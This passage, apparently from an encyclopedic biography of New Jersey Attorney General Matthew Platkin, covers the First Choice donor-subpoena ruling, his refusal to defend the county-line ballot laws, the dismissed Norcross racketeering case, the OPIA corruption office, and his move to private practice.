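After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Platkin created a Reproductive Rights Strike Force, which published a consumer alert accusing crisis pregnancy centers of deceptive practices. In 2023 he served First Choice, which runs such centers, with a subpoena for 28 categories of documents, including the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one particular webpage. His office said it wanted to ask donors whether First Choice had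 misled them into thinking it provided abortions. Neither his office nor the Division of Consumer Affairs had received a complaint from the public about the group, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026).

First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand violated its First Amendment right of association because it would scare donors away. For two years no federal court ruled on that argument. A district judge twice held that the case was premature because no state court had yet forced First Choice to hand anything over, and in December 2024 the Third Circuit agreed, 2 to 1.

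The Supreme Court heard the case on December 2, 2025. Sundeep Iyer, Platkin's chief counsel, argued that the subpoena had no force of its own because only a state court could make First Choice obey it. He warned that cases could inundate the federal courts if everyone who received a state subpoena could go straight to them. Erin Hawley, for First Choice, replied that the harm began when the subpoena arrived, since a reasonable donor would already hesitate to give.

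Questioning from Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson exposed a serious weakness in the state's position. She asked whether First Choice could still bring its claim in federal court once a state court had ruled on it. Iyer conceded that it probably could not, Howe reported in *Court appears sympathetic to faith-based pregnancy centers' argument*. First Choice could therefore probably never have brought the claim in federal court, since it would have been too early before the state court ruled and too late afterward.

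On April 29, 2026, the justices ruled unanimously for First Choice. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that an official demand for donors' names discourages people from giving while it is outstanding, even if no court enforces it. Exempting one webpage did not help the state, because the subpoena still restricted how First Choice could deal with its supporters. An offer to keep the names confidential did not help either. Gorsuch compared the case to *NAACP v. Alabama*, the 1958 decision that stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists, and asked whether a promise of secrecy would have been enough there.

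The American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, had sided with First Choice, as had its New Jersey affiliate, which backed Platkin in Paterson. That makes it hard to attribute the defeat to the court's conservative majority or the politics of abortion.

The ruling settled only whether First Choice could sue. McDonnell (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, writes for an anti-abortion group that supported First Choice, but she acknowledges that the court did not decide whether the subpoena is constitutional. She expects New Jersey to have trouble defending it, partly because in 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors. New Jersey can answer that California's rule covered charities generally, while Platkin was investigating one group for possible deception, though the lack of complaints weakens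 that answer. The justices sent the case back to the Third Circuit, with Platkin's successor, Jennifer Davenport, as the defendant.

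## Corruption cases, departure and private practice, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Platkin refused to defend a set of state election laws, against the governor's wishes. Three months later he announced racketeering charges against George Norcross, one of the most powerful Democrats in the state. Platkin won the ballot dispute, but the racketeering case failed before trial and contributed to the downfall of the office that brought it.

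### The county line

In most New Jersey counties, candidates endorsed by the county party used to appear together in one row or column of the primary ballot, called the county line. Their rivals could end up several blank spaces away, which politicians called "ballot Siberia". Andy Kim, a congressman running for the U.S. Senate, sued in federal court to end the practice before the June 2024 primary. His main opponent for the Democratic nomination was Tammy Murphy, the governor's wife, whom several large county parties had endorsed.

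Platkin had 60 days to decide whether to join the case and defend the laws behind the ballot. He gave up the rest of that time on March 17, the day before a hearing. In a letter to Judge Zahid Quraishi, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2024) called the laws unconstitutional and declined to defend them.

Courts judge this kind of election law by weighing the burden on voters and candidates against the state's reasons for the law. As evidence of the burden, Platkin's lawyers relied on Kim's experts, who had studied past primary results and run a randomized experiment with New Jersey primary voters. The experts had also separated the ballot's effect from that of the party's endorsement, and in all of this work they found that candidates on the line had an advantage.

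The state's reasons looked weak by comparison. Voters made more mistakes on these ballots than on ordinary ones, which list candidates by office. The line was supposed to show voters which candidates were allied, but it sometimes grouped people who had not chosen to run together or were running against each other. No other state designed its primary ballots this way.

A harder question was whether an attorney general may refuse to defend a state law. Platkin's lawyers acknowledged that the office traditionally defends any statute for which it can make a plausible argument. It had defended these same statutes in two earlier lawsuits, but the lawyers said the expert evidence had not existed then. They also argued that the legislature had never really chosen the county line. It first let candidates group themselves on the ballot in 1941, when state law barred parties from endorsing anyone in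 a primary, and party-endorsed lines became possible only after the U.S. Supreme Court struck down such bans in 1989. Finally, they said, no state agency administered these ballots, so the state would not be enforcing a law it refused to defend.

Murphy disagreed publicly, saying in a statement quoted in Democracy Docket's *New Jersey Attorney General Says State Primary Ballot Design is Unconstitutional* that attorneys general have a general obligation to defend statutes whatever their personal views. This is the traditional view. If an appointed official can stop defending a law whenever he finds the challengers' evidence persuasive, he has something close to a veto over the legislature. The risk was smaller in this case because the county clerks who laid out the ballots were defendants and could defend the design themselves.

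The letter is also the clearest evidence that Platkin was independent of Murphy, which some senators had doubted in 2022, since it hurt the governor's wife in the middle of her campaign. She left the race a week later. On March 29 Quraishi barred the county line from that June's Democratic primary, and a federal appeals court upheld his order in April. Kim won the nomination and then the Senate seat, and in 2025 the legislature replaced the county line with ballots organized by office. Kim had assembled the evidence before Platkin wrote, so he might well have won in court without the letter, but the letter left the laws without the state's support.

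### The charges against George Norcross

Norcross never held elected office. He was executive chairman of the insurance firm Conner Strong & Buckelew and chaired the board of Cooper Health, a hospital system in Camden. He had led South Jersey's Democratic organization for nearly a quarter century, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *South Jersey power broker George Norcross, allies charged in sweeping racketeering case* (2024).

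On June 17, 2024, Platkin unsealed a 13-count indictment of Norcross and five others: his brother Philip, a lawyer; his longtime personal attorney, William Tambussi; former Camden mayor Dana Redd; Sidney Brown, who ran a trucking company; and John O'Donnell, an executive at a housing developer. All six faced a charge of first-degree racketeering, which carries 10 to 20 years in prison. In the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's announcement, *Conspiracy Spanning Twelve Years Resulted in the Enterprise's Acquisition of Camden Waterfront* (2024), Platkin said Norcross had been "running a criminal enterprise in this state for at least the last twelve years". The announcement also stated that the defendants were presumed innocent.

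Prosecutors alleged that the group used threats to obtain property on the Camden waterfront and then collected state tax credits for the buildings there. A 2013 law had made those credits easier to get in Camden. Prosecutors also alleged that Philip Norcross and a colleague at his law firm helped shape the bill, and that George Norcross said it would be "for our friends". *State of New Jersey v. George E. Norcross, III* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2026) summarizes the allegations about three properties.

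The first was an office complex called L3. In January 2014 a nonprofit redevelopment group agreed to buy it from a state agency for about $32.7 million, and it had its own investor in mind. Philip Norcross allegedly told the group's chief executive that it was "not allowed" to use that investor and should use one the Norcrosses preferred. The chief executive took this as a threat. He knew the group's founder had once fallen out with George Norcross and the city had then cut the group's funding, and he gave in. That December the nonprofit bought the complex, appraised at $54 million, and transferred it the same day to the preferred investors' company for $1. The nonprofit made about $125,000 on the deal. Cooper Health moved in, bought a 49 percent share of the company that owned the building, and won nearly $40 million in tax credits.

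The second set of allegations involved Carl Dranoff, a Philadelphia developer. He owned apartments near the waterfront and held a view easement, a legal right that limited the height of buildings between them and the river. Norcross and his partners wanted to build an office tower there. According to prosecutors, Norcross told Dranoff on a conference call in the summer of 2016, "I'll make sure you never do business in this town again." In October he warned Dranoff of "enormous consequences". In a recorded call the next day, Norcross told a friend that he had answered "Absolutely" when Dranoff asked whether this was a threat.

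Prosecutors also alleged that the group planned to have a city agency go to court to take the easement, though the agency never filed the case. On October 24, 2016, Dranoff gave up the easement, his development rights on the waterfront and $18 million in tax credits in a deal with a cash value of $1.95 million. He believed the easement alone was worth more than he got for it.

Dranoff had an option to redevelop the third property, an empty building called Radio Lofts. In 2018 Philip Norcross allegedly suggested that city officials delay one of Dranoff's other requests to pressure him into giving up the option. The city moved to end Dranoff's rights, he sued, and they settled in 2023.

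Norcross denied wrongdoing and sat through the press conference where Platkin announced the charges. He told reporters that he wanted a trial within two weeks and that Platkin should try the case himself, "because he's a coward", according to Trapani's *'He's a coward.' Norcross calls out Platkin for filing racketeering indictment* (2024). He and four of his co-defendants pleaded not guilty on July 9. Their lawyers dismissed the indictment as a press release, according to WHYY's *George Norcross and others plead not guilty* (2024).

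### Why the case never reached a jury

Unlike most indictments, which state the charges briefly, this one set out the state's evidence in detail over 111 pages. The defendants relied on that detail in their defense, asking Judge Peter Warshaw to assume that every fact in the indictment was true and to decide whether those facts amounted to a crime.

Warshaw dismissed all 13 counts on February 26, 2025. In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, Warshaw (2025) ruled that the facts did not amount to extortion or criminal coercion, that the six defendants were not a racketeering enterprise, that Redd had committed no official misconduct, and that all the charges came too late.

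On extortion, Warshaw cited the official commentary to New Jersey's criminal code for the principle that a market economy has to tolerate a good deal of economic pressure in bargaining. He described Norcross and Dranoff as two heavyweights in a "steel cage brawl", often with lawyers present. He said Norcross's words were "boorish and indecorous", but that Norcross had a real commercial stake in the waterfront and was entitled to bargain hard. As for L3, Philip Norcross never said what would happen if the nonprofit refused, and neither the nonprofit nor its chief executive had a legal right to public funding or political support.

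Warshaw concluded as a matter of law that Norcross's words to Dranoff were ordinary bargaining, which is the most debatable part of the ruling. New Jersey's standard jury instructions allow a threat to be implied, and the threatened harm does not have to be illegal. A jury might have heard "never do business in this town again" as a warning that Norcross would turn the city government against Dranoff, which is more than one businessman refusing to deal with another.

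The time limits were a more serious problem for the state. New Jersey prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, and seven for official misconduct. The grand jury returned the indictment on June 13, 2024, so most of the charges were timely only if the alleged crimes continued past June 13, 2019. The L3 deal closed in 2014, and Dranoff agreed to give up his easement in 2016.

The state argued that the conspiracy was still going on because its goal was the tax credits, which companies tied to the defendants were still receiving. It added that the group had kept intimidating opponents and had misled reporters about L3 as late as 2022. Warshaw rejected these arguments. Nobody had alleged fraud in the credit applications, and the state had approved them.

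Platkin appealed at once. In *Attorney General Matthew J. Platkin's Statement On Norcross Decision* (2025), he argued that states had to pursue corruption because the U.S. Supreme Court had narrowed federal corruption law and the federal government was refusing to act. He said he had never promised that such cases would be easy.

Three appellate judges unanimously upheld the dismissal on January 30, 2026, ten days after Platkin left office, but for different reasons than Warshaw's. They ruled that the state had brought four counts too late: racketeering, the two conspiracy counts on L3 and the office tower, and official misconduct. No New Jersey court had previously decided whether continuing payments that are otherwise lawful prolong a conspiracy. The panel followed federal appeals courts in holding that they do not, since otherwise a conspiracy could last as long as anyone profited from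 it.

The state had also argued that Redd's alleged misconduct continued until 2018, when she got a well-paid university post that it called her reward. Otherwise, its lawyers warned, a corrupt official could escape prosecution by arranging to collect a bribe seven years and a day after leaving office. The judges answered that agreeing to the bribe is already a crime, so prosecutors would not have to wait for the payment. The indictment did not allege that anyone had promised Redd the job.

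Most of the other counts failed because they did not describe a crime. The indictment did not allege that anyone threatened Dranoff over Radio Lofts. The six counts of financial facilitation, New Jersey's term for money laundering, required property that came from a crime. The alleged extortion had produced real estate, but the tax credits came from the state. The two corporate misconduct counts depended on the other charges, so they failed too.

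The panel expressly did not decide whether Norcross's threats to Dranoff were lawful bargaining, so no appellate ruling supports Warshaw's conclusion that this kind of pressure is legal. Norcross's spokesman, Dan Fee, was wrong to say afterwards that several judges agreed the allegations "simply weren't true", because both courts assumed they were true and never required the state to prove them.

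The rulings reflect on Platkin's judgment mainly because the timing problem was visible from the start. If the conspiracies ended with the property deals, the five-year limit had expired by about the end of 2021, before he took office. Only a theory of a continuing crime could save the main charges, and no New Jersey court had accepted this one. It was legitimate to ask a court to decide the question, but very risky in a case where six people faced decades in prison, and Platkin had announced the case with little acknowledgment of the doubt.

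On February 17, 2026, the office of Platkin's successor said it would not appeal the Norcross dismissal to the state Supreme Court because its resources were "best spent on other matters". In *Attorney General's office won't appeal Norcross dismissal to N.J. Supreme Court*, Wildstein (2026) reported that Norcross's lawyer, Michael Critchley, accused Platkin of pursuing a personal political agenda. Platkin replied that career prosecutors had presented the case to a grand jury over several months, and that he would "never apologize" for holding powerful people to the same standards as everyone else. Wildstein also mentioned allegations that the prosecutors had knowingly used federal wiretaps beyond what a judge had approved. The two rulings did not address those allegations because both courts considered only the indictment.

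Norcross threatened to sue the state for $100 million for malicious prosecution. He reportedly sent letters telling more than two dozen people, including Platkin, to preserve documents for a planned lawsuit, according to WHYY's *New Jersey attorney general will not appeal dismissal of Norcross indictment*. In September 2026 he filed a $100 million defamation suit against The Philadelphia Inquirer and its editor (Simpson, 2026, *Cleared of Charges, NJ's Norcross Files $100M Defamation Suit Against Inquirer*).

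### The record of the corruption office

The Office of Public Integrity and Accountability, or OPIA, brought the Norcross case. Platkin's predecessor Gurbir Grewal created the office in 2018 and had it report directly to the attorney general, rather than through the Division of Criminal Justice, to make sensitive cases more independent. It prosecuted public corruption and police misconduct, and from 2019 it also investigated every death in an encounter with police.

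By 2026 legislators in both parties were calling the office ineffective. The Norcross case was their best-known example, but there were others. *NJ corruption office that went up against George Norcross and lost* (Warren, 2026) reported that courts dismissed 14 indictments of officers and staff at the Edna Mahan women's prison that grew out of violent removals of women from their cells. That failure is arguably worse for an accountability office than the Norcross case, because the alleged victims were prisoners in state custody. Other prosecutions ended in reversals or findings that prosecutors had made errors.

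In *The history of New Jersey's Office of Public Integrity and Accountability*, Knapp (2026) cites a commission report issued by Platkin's office, which lists more than 1,000 investigations and more than 150 successful dispositions in corruption cases where OPIA had filed charges. OPIA also handled more than 115 investigations of fatal police encounters.

The 150 cases are too many to dismiss OPIA as a failure, but they do not show how well it did under Platkin. The count starts in 2018, more than three years before he arrived, and comes from the office whose work it measures. It also does not show how many cases failed, so it cannot give a success rate. A guilty plea by a minor local official and a conviction of a party boss would each count once. OPIA may well have been good at routine cases and done badly in the large, legally difficult ones that made its reputation.

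### The handover to Jennifer Davenport

Platkin left office on January 20, 2026, because Murphy's term ended. Murphy had served the two consecutive terms that the state constitution allows, and Mikie Sherrill, also a Democrat, won the November 2025 election to succeed him. Platkin could have served another term only if Sherrill had nominated him and the Senate had confirmed him again. Senate President Nick Scutari was by then a vocal critic of OPIA.

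Sherrill chose Jennifer Davenport, who had worked as both a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. At her hearing in January, Davenport said she "didn't go into law enforcement to pick fights" and promised better relations with police and legislators. Ebert (2026), in *NJ Senate Confirms Davenport as AG on Less-Politics Promises*, contrasted this with Platkin's clashes with lawmakers over his investigations of police and political insiders. The Senate confirmed Davenport 38 to 0 on February 24, after she had served five weeks as acting attorney general, much faster and by a much wider margin than it had confirmed Platkin.

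Davenport kept much of Platkin's corruption program, but she let the Norcross case end and closed OPIA as a separate office, effective September 8, 2026. OPIA's work moved into a reorganized Division of Criminal Justice with six deputy directors. Davenport said this would let prosecutors share information and use their resources more efficiently.

The corruption unit remained in place under Rebecca Schuman, a former federal prosecutor who had led OPIA's corruption work since June. The unit that investigates deaths in police encounters also continued, as state law requires. It now reports to Andrew Wellbrock, one of the prosecutors in the Norcross case, whom Davenport kept on.

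OPIA no longer reports directly to the attorney general. Grewal had set up direct reporting to keep corruption cases out of the ordinary chain of command, but prosecutors now have to go through that chain to reach Davenport. More supervision might catch a weak case earlier. It also gives more officials a chance to slow down a case against somebody powerful, which was the problem OPIA was supposed to solve.

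### After the attorney general's office

Platkin took a post at New York University and founded a law firm, Platkin LLP, with former colleagues. In March 2026 the firm sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had worsened a user's mental health.

He already knew the subject, having led the letter about chatbots that OpenAI received the previous December. As attorney general, he could ask for safeguards for the public, but in private practice he has to show that a product harmed a particular client. If that client was already unwell, it may be hard to prove how much of the decline the chatbot caused.
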